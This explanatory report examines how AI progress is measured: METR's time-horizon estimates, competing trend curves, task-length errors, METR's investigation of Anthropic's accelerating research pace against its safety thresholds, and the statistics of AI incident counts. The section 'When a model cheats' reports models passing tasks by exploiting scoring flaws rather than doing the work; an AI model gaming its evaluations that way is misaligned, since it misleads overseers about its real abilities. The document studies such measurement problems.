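Whether Claude Opus 4.6 is ahead of trend depends on the baseline. METR put the time horizon of the model, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. That is twice what the baseline since 2019 predicts, a lead of about seven months, but it is in line with the baseline since 2024 in the same edition.

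The score for Opus 4.6 is too uncertain to show which baseline is right. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR's interval runs from 5 to 66 hours, a range that includes every prediction in the table. He concludes that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could be real or a statistical artefact.

Changing editions alone shortened the estimated doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89, which makes progress look about a fifth faster. Yet most of the new estimates for individual models fell within the old confidence intervals. METR also re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models in the first edition, partly because some were no longer available, so the change in which models were included may explain some of the difference.

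The years since 2024 may also be a poor baseline. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January edition, puts recent growth at about 10 times a year, up from about 3 times before 2024. It attributes the faster pace to the growth of reinforcement learning and expects growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once this kind of training takes up a sizable share of computing budgets. If that is right, the recent rate is a long burst, and an analyst who treats it as normal will mistake the end of the burst for a drop below the long-run trend.

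### Four growth curves that fit equally well

METR first estimates each AI model's horizon and then draws a line through them. An independent re-analysis in early 2026 combined the two steps in one Bayesian model, which starts with a plausible range for every unknown quantity and narrows it using the data. The data were individual AI models' results on individual tasks, up to GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

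The model has the same structure as the ECI, with tasks in place of benchmarks. A task's difficulty is the sum of a part that depends on how long the task takes people and a random part, because tasks of the same length are not equally hard for AI. The random part was large enough that a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length was as hard as a typical task 4.7 times as long. METR's own curve treats all tasks of the same length as equally hard.

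Four curves for how the ability of AI models changes over time (a straight line, a quadratic, a power law and a saturating curve that levels off) fitted the data almost equally well. Each allowed for some random variation between models released at the same time. Their scores for predicting results left out of the fit differed by about 6 points at most, too little to choose between them. The average squared error of their predicted probabilities was 0.067 for all four.

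The curves differed far more in their forecasts than in their fit to the data. One threshold in the re-analysis was a horizon of 125 years of human work at 80% success, which some forecasters associate with fully automated coding. An equal mix of the quadratic and the power law reached it around April 2031 on average. The straight line reached it about 1.7 years later, and the saturating curve almost never reached it.

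A METR researcher replied that the record goes back to GPT-2 in 2019 and that some of the curves would probably fit those early years badly. The researcher expected the straight line and a slightly steepening power law to fit best. After the re-analyst added the older models, the fit scores still differed by only about 3 points. The longer record showed a kink that every smooth curve fit poorly, but the re-analysis never tested a line with a breakpoint, so it leaves open whether progress changed pace at a particular date. Like Epoch AI's comparison of curves, it shows that past results are weak evidence of whether the pace is still rising.

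METR staff and the re-analyst also disagreed about the 80% horizon. The re-analysis gave two versions of it, one for a task of average difficulty for its length and one for a random task of that length. The second is much shorter because a few unusually hard tasks pull down the average success rate. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the two versions were 21 minutes and under 1 minute, while METR had published about 15 minutes. The re-analyst first took METR's figure for the average-difficulty version, but accepted that this was wrong after METR staff explained that it is closer to the random-task version. Another Bayesian model, built by a statistician who works with METR, gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The choice of definition moved the forecast date for the 125-year threshold by only about ten months, because it changes the level of the trend but hardly affects its slope.

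### Why the newest estimates are the least certain

METR needs tasks on both sides of a model's horizon to locate it precisely, some that the model usually completes and some that it usually fails. Its shortest task takes one second and its longest takes between 20 and 30 hours. A model with a one-hour horizon has plenty of tasks on both sides. For Opus 4.6, nearly all the tasks are shorter than the horizon, so the estimate depends heavily on how steeply the model's success rate falls as those tasks get longer.

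With β at 0.6, a 12-hour horizon implies 37% success on 30-hour tasks, and a 66-hour horizon implies 62%. If the test had ten such tasks, the model would complete about four in the first case and six in the second, a difference that could easily be luck. The interval from 5 to 66 hours covers 3.7 doublings, or about 15 months of progress at a doubling time of four months. Kwa says the error bars used to be about a factor of 2 in each direction, or about eight months from end to end.

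Even results on very short tasks affect the horizon estimate. When METR refitted the curve as if Opus 4.6 had completed every task under 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though this assumption improved its results. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on trivial tasks, so a few failures there make the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve falls to 50% success at a longer task length.

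The table shows how METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 changes with other choices METR examined. The common-slope value is calculated from METR's noise-adjusted figure.

| Method | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Before the March 2026 correction | about 14.5 hours |
| Standard method since then | 12 hours |
| Same slope β for every model | about 8.4 hours |
| Standard method, adjusted for errors in task lengths | 7.6 hours |
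| Unpublished tasks only | 7.2 hours |
| Unpublished tasks only, adjusted for errors in task lengths | 5.3 hours |

The common slope deserves some weight because it predicted results on unseen task families better than any other curve METR tried. The estimate drops on unpublished tasks mainly because they exclude RE-Bench, a public set of five AI research tasks, and a handful of tasks can move the estimate a long way. On four of the five, success rates rose from between 0 and 50% for Opus 4.5 to between 86 and 100% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the tasks, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate.

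Most of these choices hardly change the horizons of earlier models such as GPT-5, so Opus 4.6 can still be compared with the 5.7 hours that the baseline since 2019 predicts. Its lowest value in the table is close to that prediction, and its standard value is twice that. METR warns against relying on the noise-adjusted figures, and combining every choice that lowers the estimate would be as selective as picking the choices that raise it. But the range is wide enough that Opus 4.6 alone is poor evidence of an acceleration.

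Claude Mythos Preview was beyond the range of the test. METR reported a horizon of "at least 16 hours", and it added its warning about values above that level in May, when it put the model on the chart. A true value of 16 hours would be less than half a doubling above Opus 4.6, which would be slow progress, while 48 hours would be two doublings above it, which would be very fast. The test could not distinguish the two. In an earlier informal poll about where the horizon would stand at the end of 2026, METR staff gave on average only about a 60% chance that the question would have a clear answer, because METR had too few tasks longer than 8 hours.

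Some analysts fill the gap by converting index scores into hours. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* describes a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months. Benjamin Todd used Anthropic's version of the index in a similar way to estimate that the best models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. But a converted horizon contains no new evidence from long tasks. If the index starts rising faster, the converted horizon will too, so agreement between them doesn't independently confirm that progress has sped up.

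### The March 2026 correction

Until March 2026, METR's fitting procedure penalized large values of β, which made the fitted curves shallower than the results supported. Most tasks are shorter than a strong model's horizon, so a shallower curve through the same results reaches 50% at a longer task length. For a weak model, most tasks are longer than the horizon, and the shallower curve reaches 50% at a shorter task length. The mistake therefore overestimated the horizons of strong models and underestimated those of weak ones, which made progress look faster than it was.

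Removing the penalty cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or one month of progress at the January edition's fastest rate. Over a two-year baseline, lowering the last point by 20% lengthens the doubling time by about 4%. A small mistake in the method can therefore make the newest model look further ahead than it is while hardly changing the long-run trend.

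### Errors that move the line and errors that bend it

An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor leaves the doubling time unchanged, because it moves the whole line up or down on a logarithmic scale. Many of the doubtful choices in METR's method cause errors of this kind. ErnestScribbler (2026) tested several of them in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. METR ignores failed human attempts, partly because people often fail for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. Taking those attempts into account raised models' horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error in human times as large as the typical difference between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

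An error that grows with the length of the task is more serious, because it changes the slope of the trend line. Kwa credits his colleague Tom Cunningham with pointing out that most of METR's longer tasks have only estimated human completion times. As of early 2026, people had been timed completing only about five of the thirty longest tasks. If the estimates are systematically too high or too low, METR could be misjudging how much progress accelerated in 2025.

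Suppose the true doubling time is a steady seven months, or 1.7 doublings a year. Suppose also that METR's estimates of task length are right for short tasks but double the true length for long ones, and that the best models move from the short tasks to the long ones within a year. The measured time horizon would then double 2.7 times that year, or once every 4.4 months. The error alone would produce a slope ratio of about 1.6.

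METR's checks suggest a smaller error. The lengths of the longest tasks are probably overestimates, because tasks with large upward errors are more likely to rank among the longest. But when METR treated every task longer than 8 hours as an 8-hour task, recent horizons fell by only 10 to 15%. METR also added artificial errors to the task lengths and used their effect to estimate what removing the real errors would do. This suggested a reduction of about 30% for the best models, although METR could not rule out anything from zero to 60%. A 30% reduction is about half a doubling, so in the example an error of that size would make a true doubling time of seven months look like 5.4 months. The errors made little difference to 50% horizons before Opus 4.5, so this bias would look like a recent acceleration.

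The opposite bias is also possible. ErnestScribbler notes that METR may have given harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make those tasks seem shorter and lead to an underestimate of recent progress. METR has the data to check this, and ErnestScribbler has asked for it.

### When a model cheats

A model sometimes passes a task by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work. METR looks for such runs using keyword searches, AI models and manual checks. Several people then review the suspicious runs and rescore them where necessary. Because a saturated test has too few long tasks, a few disputed runs can largely determine the result. METR's time-horizon estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranges from 11 hours to over 270, depending on how METR scores the runs in which the model cheated.

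That range, from 11 to 270 hours, covers 4.6 doublings, or about a year and a half of progress at four months each. The curve from the earlier example shows why it is so wide. With β at 0.6, an 11-hour horizon implies 35% success on 30-hour tasks, and a 270-hour horizon implies 79%. Once a model passes more than half of the longest tasks, its 50% horizon is longer than any task in the test, so METR has to extrapolate to find it.

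Neither way of scoring runs with cheating is clearly right. Counting them as failures may hide a model's ability to do the task honestly, but counting them as successes gives it credit for work it didn't do. If newer models cheat more often than older ones, the choice of rule affects their scores more, so a strict rule could hide an acceleration that a lenient one would exaggerate.

### A parallel case in cybersecurity

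The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, estimates time horizons for cybersecurity tasks. After it had published two successive estimates of the doubling time, two new models scored above both trends. The institute judged it too early to call this a new trend.

That caution was reasonable even though both models' results were in the same direction. A result that beats two baselines is less likely to depend on the choice of baseline, but two scores are too few to distinguish a jump from a lasting acceleration.

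### Longer tasks and less tidy ones

METR has addressed saturation by making the test harder. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the update that Kinniment and colleagues published in November. The update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and tasks that are more open-ended. The lengths of the new tasks are again estimates, so Cunningham's concern still applies.

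The update appears to show the fast pace continuing. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that models including GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about one work week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. If a work week is 40 hours, Astra's horizon in September 2026 was 3.7 doublings above GPT-5's horizon of 3 hours thirteen months earlier. Starting from those 3 hours, the January edition's baseline since 2019 would have predicted about 12 hours, and the two baselines since 2024 would have predicted 36 and 64 hours.

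On this rough comparison, progress was much faster than the long-run trend but no faster than it had been since 2024. The figures are second-hand and come from different sets of tasks, so a moderate change of pace could easily go undetected. A doubtful estimate in the middle of a record can also mislead in either direction. Going from 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February to 40 hours by September takes one doubling every four months. Starting from the lowest estimate of 5.3 hours, it takes one every 2.4 months. Using that lower estimate would therefore remove the apparent acceleration before February but create another after it.

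The models did worse on tasks that need judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. As with the ECI, a trend in checkable tasks may not hold for the rest of AI research.

Naam makes a stronger version of this objection, using data that OpenAI and Google have published about their own staff's work. He estimates that the 80% success horizon for real tasks is about 9 minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI, where he adjusts for unclear requests and faulty tools. On METR's chart, Claude Mythos Preview's horizon is about 4 hours. Part of the gap is expected, because METR times people who are new to a task, and an expert who knows the project may be up to ten times faster.

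Even a large gap in level does not show that the trend is wrong, because METR found similar exponential growth in other kinds of work where horizons were far shorter. Kwa reports that horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. Naam's evidence is more relevant to the trend because it concerns growth. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolating METR's chart would predict. This directly challenges the idea that real work is speeding up at the same rate, but it rests on a few months of data from one company.

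## An outside investigation of one developer's rate of progress

In October 2026 some of Anthropic's strongest models were still unreleased, so public capability records could not show how fast they were improving. METR had to use the company's internal data. Its findings are directly relevant to Anthropic's safety rules, because Anthropic, like OpenAI and Google DeepMind, treats a large enough speedup in AI progress as a warning sign in itself.

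### Safety rules tied to a past rate

Each company has a policy that lists capabilities calling for stronger precautions, including the ability to speed up AI research. The table shows how the 2025 editions of these policies described a speedup.

| Policy | Baseline | Size of the change | How long it must last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Average progress from early 2018 to early 2024 | Two years of progress in one | One year, observed or projected |
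| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Progress in 2024 | A new generation of models in a fifth of the time | Several months |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | "Historical rates" | "Substantially" faster | Not stated |

Anthropic measured progress in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in methods. It estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year, so two years of progress in one year meant roughly 1,000-fold growth. OpenAI gave the step from its o1 model to o3 as an example of a generation, and a step of that size in about four weeks would cross the threshold. OpenAI's rule also applied to a model that could work as a superhuman research scientist, whatever the rate of progress.

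Google DeepMind's wording is too vague for an analyst to test. Anthropic compares progress with a fixed period, which usefully keeps the baseline from rising. If the comparison were always with the previous two years, progress could speed up by a third every two years and never count as a doubling. But METR's baseline for Anthropic runs from March 2024 to October 2025, almost entirely after the years in the 2025 policy, so its slope ratio of 1.9 does not show whether the rate of progress has doubled relative to those years.

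Anthropic kept a factor of two when it rewrote its policy in February 2026, but its August Risk Report used a different comparison. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. Comparing the current pace with a hypothetical pace without AI can give a different answer from comparing it with the past. If a company doubled its pace by hiring more people, it would be progressing twice as fast as before, but the factor due to AI would be 1. If its other sources of progress stopped and AI made up the loss, its pace would be unchanged even though AI was responsible for much of it.

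### Slope ratios in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document about the model's tests and risks, compared the slope of the AECI before and after a breakpoint. The result depended heavily on the breakpoint chosen. According to Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with one breakpoint, a ratio of 1.86, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with another, a ratio of about 4.3. The slopes before the breakpoints are nearly the same, so almost all of the difference between the ratios comes from the slopes after them.

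A single jump could produce ratios like these without any lasting acceleration. When Anthropic released its next model, Claude Opus 4.7, it reported that Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above a line fitted to eight earlier frontier models. That line rose 13.6 points a year. The table assumes that progress stayed on the old line and then jumped by 5.8 points, and shows the slope an analyst would measure from different starting points to Mythos Preview.

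| Start of the recent period | Recent slope (points a year) | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months before Mythos Preview | 48.4 | 3.6 |
| 6 months before | 25.2 | 1.9 |
| 12 months before | 19.4 | 1.4 |

The jump raises the ratio more when the recent period is shorter, so a high ratio from a late breakpoint is weak evidence that fast progress will continue.

Converting the score into hours adds uncertainty. Forecasting AI Futures equated the rise since Claude Opus 4.6 with 2.86 doublings of METR's time horizon in two months, which would take the horizon from 12 hours to 87. Todd started from the same model's score and estimated about 40 hours.

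Opus 4.7 was only about 1 point above the old trend line, which Anthropic considered within the trend's error. That fits the idea that Mythos Preview scored so well because it was larger. If Anthropic's researchers had suddenly become much more productive, a model released after Mythos Preview should have benefited too, unless most of the work on it was already finished. The slope ratio is calculated only from models that set a record. Opus 4.7 scored lower than Mythos Preview, so it was left out, even though it was one of the most useful observations for telling a jump from an acceleration.

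Anthropic's later estimates were less extreme. According to Zvi, the speedup was given as 1.5 or more in the card for Claude Opus 5.5, which came out in September, and as about 1.7 in the card for Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae explains that METR's estimate of 1.9 is higher than the Haiku figure because METR added newer models that Anthropic had not released. The rise from 1.5 to 1.7 to 1.9 may not be a trend, because the first figure is a lower bound and the later estimates share most of their data. That overlap also means the estimates can't count as separate confirmations.

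### METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic also publishes risk reports arguing that its models are safe enough to use. In the February 2026 report, it argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and any less capable Anthropic model posed very little risk of catastrophe from automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed that argument in May and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion.

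METR mainly criticized a survey of how staff used the model. It objected to the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions, and cited its own earlier research showing how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. It therefore thought the results were little evidence about the overall risk. For this review, METR also used non-public material, some of which Anthropic had shared for an earlier review. By then, the report no longer covered Anthropic's best model. METR noted in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the report's claims did not extend to that model, Mythos Preview.

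METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a substantial acceleration before AI could fully automate research. If AI assistance halved the time every researcher needed for every task, the work would go twice as fast even though people still made all the decisions. A safety case that covers only full automation would leave out this kind of acceleration.

The August report addressed speed, and METR saw both the public version and a longer private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. In the private version, its central estimate of the speedup was just below 2 times. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that a true speedup above 2 times was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading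 indicator implied a 1.97-times speedup, and considered "roughly two" more informative than "less than two".

METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

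No available measurement can distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's later estimate for the AECI is 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Treating that interval loosely as a probability distribution gives about a 40% chance that the true ratio is above 2. A company with a threshold of 2 has to decide in advance how sure it must be. If the interval stays proportionally as wide, its top reaches 2 when the estimate is about 1.4, and its bottom reaches 2 when the estimate is about 2.5. An early warning should use a figure near 1.4, because by the time a company is confident that the pace has doubled, progress has usually been faster for many months.

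### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's staff carried out the main investigation from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to METR's summary, which Zvi reprints, the information they could see included benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, the efficiency of Anthropic's training methods over time, headcount, code output, spending on AI agents, and staff surveys broken down by team. METR held about 15 interviews with key staff and met frequently with two researchers who, in its view, knew more than anyone else at Anthropic about measuring the acceleration. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

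METR's independence matters because Anthropic invited it to investigate while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. KSL reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, although AI companies do give it free access to their models. McCandlish said in the statement carried by ETV Bharat that METR had complete independence to reach its own conclusions.

METR estimates from AECI scores that Anthropic's progress has sped up by a factor of 1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Considering everything it saw, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the earlier rate, and would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. This second range is wider because the first leaves out doubts about whether the AECI measures the right thing and whether the baseline is fair. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly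 Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's team still did not fully agree among themselves.

METR thinks Anthropic's growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later speedup look larger than it was. If the normal pace were 20% faster than the one METR measured, the slope ratio would fall from 1.9 to about 1.6. The AECI's focus on checkable tasks may also exaggerate the speedup. But METR notes signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and evidence that the AECI has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

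The newest points come from three unreleased models, which The Indian Express lists by the codenames METR received. Model 2 finished training in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. METR's chart also includes an unreleased model from 2022. Zvi acknowledges that without the three new models, someone could still argue that progress jumped at Mythos and otherwise kept its old pace, but he thinks the new models rule that out.

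Released models are usually charted by release date, but unreleased models need some other date, such as the end of training. Mixing the two would place the newest models too early relative to the others and make recent progress look faster than it was. For example, if progress appeared to be 1.9 times the old pace over twelve months but had really taken fourteen, the correct ratio would be about 1.6. Anyone who refits the record should therefore date all the models by the same event.

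METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions make the work harder to check, but said that revealing exactly what drives the speedup would show others how to go faster. Even full publication might not have settled the question. METR writes that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

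The redactions make some of METR's conclusions harder to check than others. METR published its AECI chart, and outsiders have already redrawn it with other trend lines, although they have to accept the scores Anthropic supplied. They can therefore check, at least roughly, whether the pace changed, but they can do much less to check why.

### Ruling out faster growth in compute

More training compute makes models better, but on an index like the AECI, compute that grows by a steady percentage adds about the same number of points every year. Compute could therefore explain an acceleration only if its growth rate had risen. METR had figures for training compute in many parts of Anthropic's work, and says it is confident that faster compute growth did not cause the acceleration.

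If that is right, the other sources of progress must have sped up by much more than 1.9 times. Suppose the old pace was 15 points a year and growing compute supplied half of it. Compute still supplies 7.5 points, so with a total of 28.5, the other sources must have risen from 7.5 points to 21, a factor of 2.8. If compute supplied two-thirds of the old pace, the factor would be 3.7. This helps explain why METR regarded a clear acceleration as surprising. It expected research effort to have diminishing returns and progress to depend on compute, so doubling the overall pace would take a remarkable increase in something else.

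METR's statement covers only training compute. Researchers also use compute for experiments, and having more of it for that purpose could speed up progress without any change in how AI is used. Better ideas or more staff could do the same. METR lists causes other than AI as one reason it may be overestimating the acceleration. It thinks these causes probably played a large role in late 2025, when the faster pace began.

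### How much of the speedup comes from AI

METR estimated that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports METR's caution that the figure is uncertain. METR also believes that AI's share has grown over time, so whatever started the acceleration a year earlier may not be the main cause of the faster pace in October 2026.

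If AI accounts for 80% of the increase in Anthropic's pace, Anthropic is moving about 1.6 times as fast as it would without the added help from AI, which is less than double. With the old pace set at 1 and the new one at 1.9, AI supplies 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and the pace without that contribution would have been 1.18. If AI was already raising the pace by 10% before October 2025, the factor is about 1.7, counting that earlier help. If AI's share of the acceleration is only half, the factor is about 1.3, or 1.4 with the same allowance for earlier help.

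By METR's central numbers, Anthropic's progress is close to double its past pace but somewhat less than double what it would be without AI. The comparison Anthropic used in its August report would therefore give a different answer from a comparison with the past. This may explain some of the disagreement over whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold, which Ajeya Cotra thinks it has. The central estimate could be too low as well as too high. At the top of METR's interval, 2.8, the same 80% would imply a factor slightly above 2.

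Some of the evidence for AI's contribution comes from informal Slack polls of Anthropic's staff. The Indian Express reports that users of the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive on average as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, users of Claude Mythos 5 had reported about half that gain. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, according to Infobae, because people answered with little thought and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

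Speeding up people's work can speed up the company much less. Suppose people's work takes half the time needed to develop a better model, and waiting for experiments and training runs takes the other half. Making people 12 times as fast shortens the total to 0.5 + 0.5/12, or 54% of what it was, so the company develops models 1.8 times as fast. If waiting takes two-thirds of the time, the same gain makes the company 1.4 times as fast. If it takes one-third, the factor is 2.6. The polls are therefore compatible with METR's estimate, but also with almost any other estimate METR might have reached.

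Earlier productivity claims had the same weakness. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had made staff about four times as productive. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, examined what that number could mean. On one straightforward reading, Anthropic would be just as happy to give up AI if all its technical employees could do everything, including meetings and thinking, at four times their normal speed. Redwood Research thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were that useful.

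Code output is less subjective, but hard to convert into a measure of research progress. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) applied several standard economic models to this figure, and under every one, coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's effective output. He assumed, however, that a line of code was as good and as concise as before 2025. AI models can easily write long code, and if the same program now takes twice as many lines, the real increase is fourfold. Kwa says that others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

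This evidence suggests that AI is helping a lot, but it does not show whether the share is 80% or 50%. Data by team would be a better test, and METR had surveys for individual teams and code output for some of them. If AI is the main cause, the teams that adopted it earliest should have sped up first, and teams waiting mostly on training runs should have gained least. A cause that helped everyone equally, such as a better training method, would not produce that pattern.

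### One jump, several jumps or a lasting acceleration

In one year, a jump can add as much progress as a doubling of pace. If the old pace is 15 points a year, close to Anthropic's, a 14-point jump brings the first year's gain to 29 points, the same as a slope change to 29 points a year. The table compares the two in points gained since October 2025, with the jump placed at Mythos Preview in April 2026.

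| Date | Old pace | Old pace plus a 14-point jump | 29 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| April 2026, just after the jump | 7.5 | 21.5 | 14.5 |
| July 2026 | 11.3 | 25.3 | 21.8 |
| October 2026 | 15 | 29 | 29 |
| January 2027 | 18.8 | 32.8 | 36.3 |
| April 2027 | 22.5 | 36.5 | 43.5 |

The two paths meet in October 2026, just as METR finished its work, so the total rise over the year can't separate them, but the rise from April to October can. After a jump in April, the index would gain only 7.5 points in those months, compared with 14.5 if the pace had doubled. This is why Models 2, 3 and 4 matter so much. The slopes of the two paths differ by 14 points a year over this period, and the standard error of the slope was about 4 points a year in the earlier example of four releases over half a year. Even a few models could be enough to tell the paths apart, provided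 their errors are independent.

The jump at Mythos was about 6 points above the old line, which is less than half of the year's roughly 14 points of extra progress. Without it, the year's rise would have been about 23 points instead of 29, or roughly 1.5 times the old pace. dprkay's informal fit, which allowed both a jump and a change of slope, gave a similar ratio of 1.63. A jump at Mythos plus a moderate acceleration therefore fits the rough numbers at least as well as a doubling of the pace alone.

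Two jumps would fit as well. Progress could have kept its old pace apart from a 6-point jump in April and an 8-point jump with one of the unreleased models in the summer or autumn. There might be only one or two scores after the second jump, too few to show whether the index had returned to its old slope. If jumps of about 7 points then kept coming every six months, the index would rise 29 points a year, which in practice would be the same as a faster pace. A forecaster needs to know whether the jumps will continue, and that depends on what causes them.

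A larger model can bring progress forward only if the company later lacks the compute to make the next one larger still. METR's finding on training compute is evidence against a series of jumps from ever larger models, but a company could still produce one large model by concentrating its compute on a single run, without changing the overall growth rate. Todd also considered chance and catching up as explanations for the Mythos result. Catching up would be temporary, because a company that is learning methods its rivals already use has less left to learn as it draws level.

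If AI assistance is the main cause, the faster pace should last, because the researchers keep their tools and the tools improve. METR found no evidence of a major bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it is not confident of this, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more information. CNA reports that METR thought AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of model training. If AI becomes able to do so, the pace could rise again, and a trend line with a single bend in October 2025 would then understate progress.

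McCandlish said on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace "in the coming weeks", including where it stands against the Responsible Scaling Policy. That analysis could help distinguish between the explanations sooner if it gave the date, score and training compute for every model and repeated the fit allowing for a jump at Mythos. Otherwise, the main evidence will come from new models. In the example, the two paths are 3.5 points apart in January 2027, about the margin of error of one score in the public index, and 7 points apart by April.

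## Counting AI incidents when reporting and use both grow

Recorded AI incidents rose from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026*. If the incidents were independent, chance alone would almost never produce a 55% rise in counts this large. But more use of AI or more press coverage could explain the rise, even if AI systems became no more dangerous.

### Who counts AI incidents, and how

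Stanford's yearly figures come from the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public archive that opened in 2020. Its editors work from press articles, court filings and other public documents. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an AI incident as an alleged event in which an AI system played a part in harm or near harm to people, property or the environment. Each document is a report, and all reports on one event belong to one incident, so a second newspaper article or a later lawsuit does not raise the number of incidents. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reports that the archive then held over 750 incidents and more than 3,000 reports, or about four reports per incident.

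The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a second record that relies on software instead of editors. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service called Event Registry processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an event. Language models then classify each AI-related event as an incident (actual harm), a hazard (potential harm) or neither. The OECD says this produces about ten incidents and hazards a day in one place and thirty in another. The running total on its website fits the higher rate better. It rose from about 18,935 in one OECD listing, whose newest entry is dated 10 November 2026, to about 19,011 in a later OECD listing, whose newest entry is dated 12 November.

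| Record | What it counts | Source of reports | Latest figures | Changes of method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Events with harm or near harm | Public documents, reviewed by editors | 148 new entries in May–July 2026 | Rules grow over time; new guide in October 2026 |
| OECD monitor | News events involving harm or potential harm | News articles, classified by language models | 435 incidents in January 2026; six-month average of 326 a month | Language models replaced older software in November 2024 |
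| AI Index | AIID incidents per year | AIID | 362 in 2025, 233 in 2024 | Past years change as the AIID does |

Stanford HAI points out that the AIID and the OECD monitor both show a sharp increase in recorded incidents. But both depend heavily on the news, so growing press interest in AI would raise both counts. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence of growing harm than agreement between two independent records would be.

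### Three factors in every count

An incident count is the product of three quantities:

recorded incidents = exposure × incidents per unit of exposure × share reported

Suppose an AI agent has 10 recorded incidents in one year and 16 in the next, while its use doubles. To compare two independent counts over periods of equal length, an analyst can divide their difference by the square root of their sum:

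z = (16 − 10) / √(16 + 10) ≈ 1.2

This is below the usual threshold of 1.96, so there is no clear rise in the counts. With the first year's use as one unit of exposure, the rate fell from 10 to 8 incidents per unit. That fall isn't clear either, because the 95% interval for the ratio of the new rate to the old runs from about 0.4 to 1.8. The agent could have become much safer or considerably more dangerous.

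With 1,000 and 1,600 incidents, the interval would run only from 0.74 to 0.87, and the recorded rate would clearly have fallen. But even a precise recorded rate can be misleading if the share of incidents reported changes. The table uses the earlier counts of 10 and 16 and assumes that half of all incidents were recorded in the first year. The true number that year would then be 20, or 20 per unit of use.

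| Share reported in the second year | True incidents in the second year | Incidents per unit of use | Change in the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 64 | 32 | up 60% |
| 40% | 40 | 20 | none |
| 50% | 32 | 16 | down 20% |
| 80% | 20 | 10 | down 50% |

The recorded counts are the same in every row, so no statistical test on them can distinguish the rows. A longer record would help only if it included information about use and reporting.

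The share of incidents that gets reported can rise or fall. Growing concern about AI makes journalists look for more incidents, but a newspaper that covered the first fabricated court citation may ignore the hundredth. The AIID's count rose 55% in 2025. If use grew by more than that and the share reported stayed the same, the rate of incidents per unit of use fell. Atherton and McGregor themselves warn researchers not to treat the database's counts as comparative safety rates without a defensible measure of exposure.

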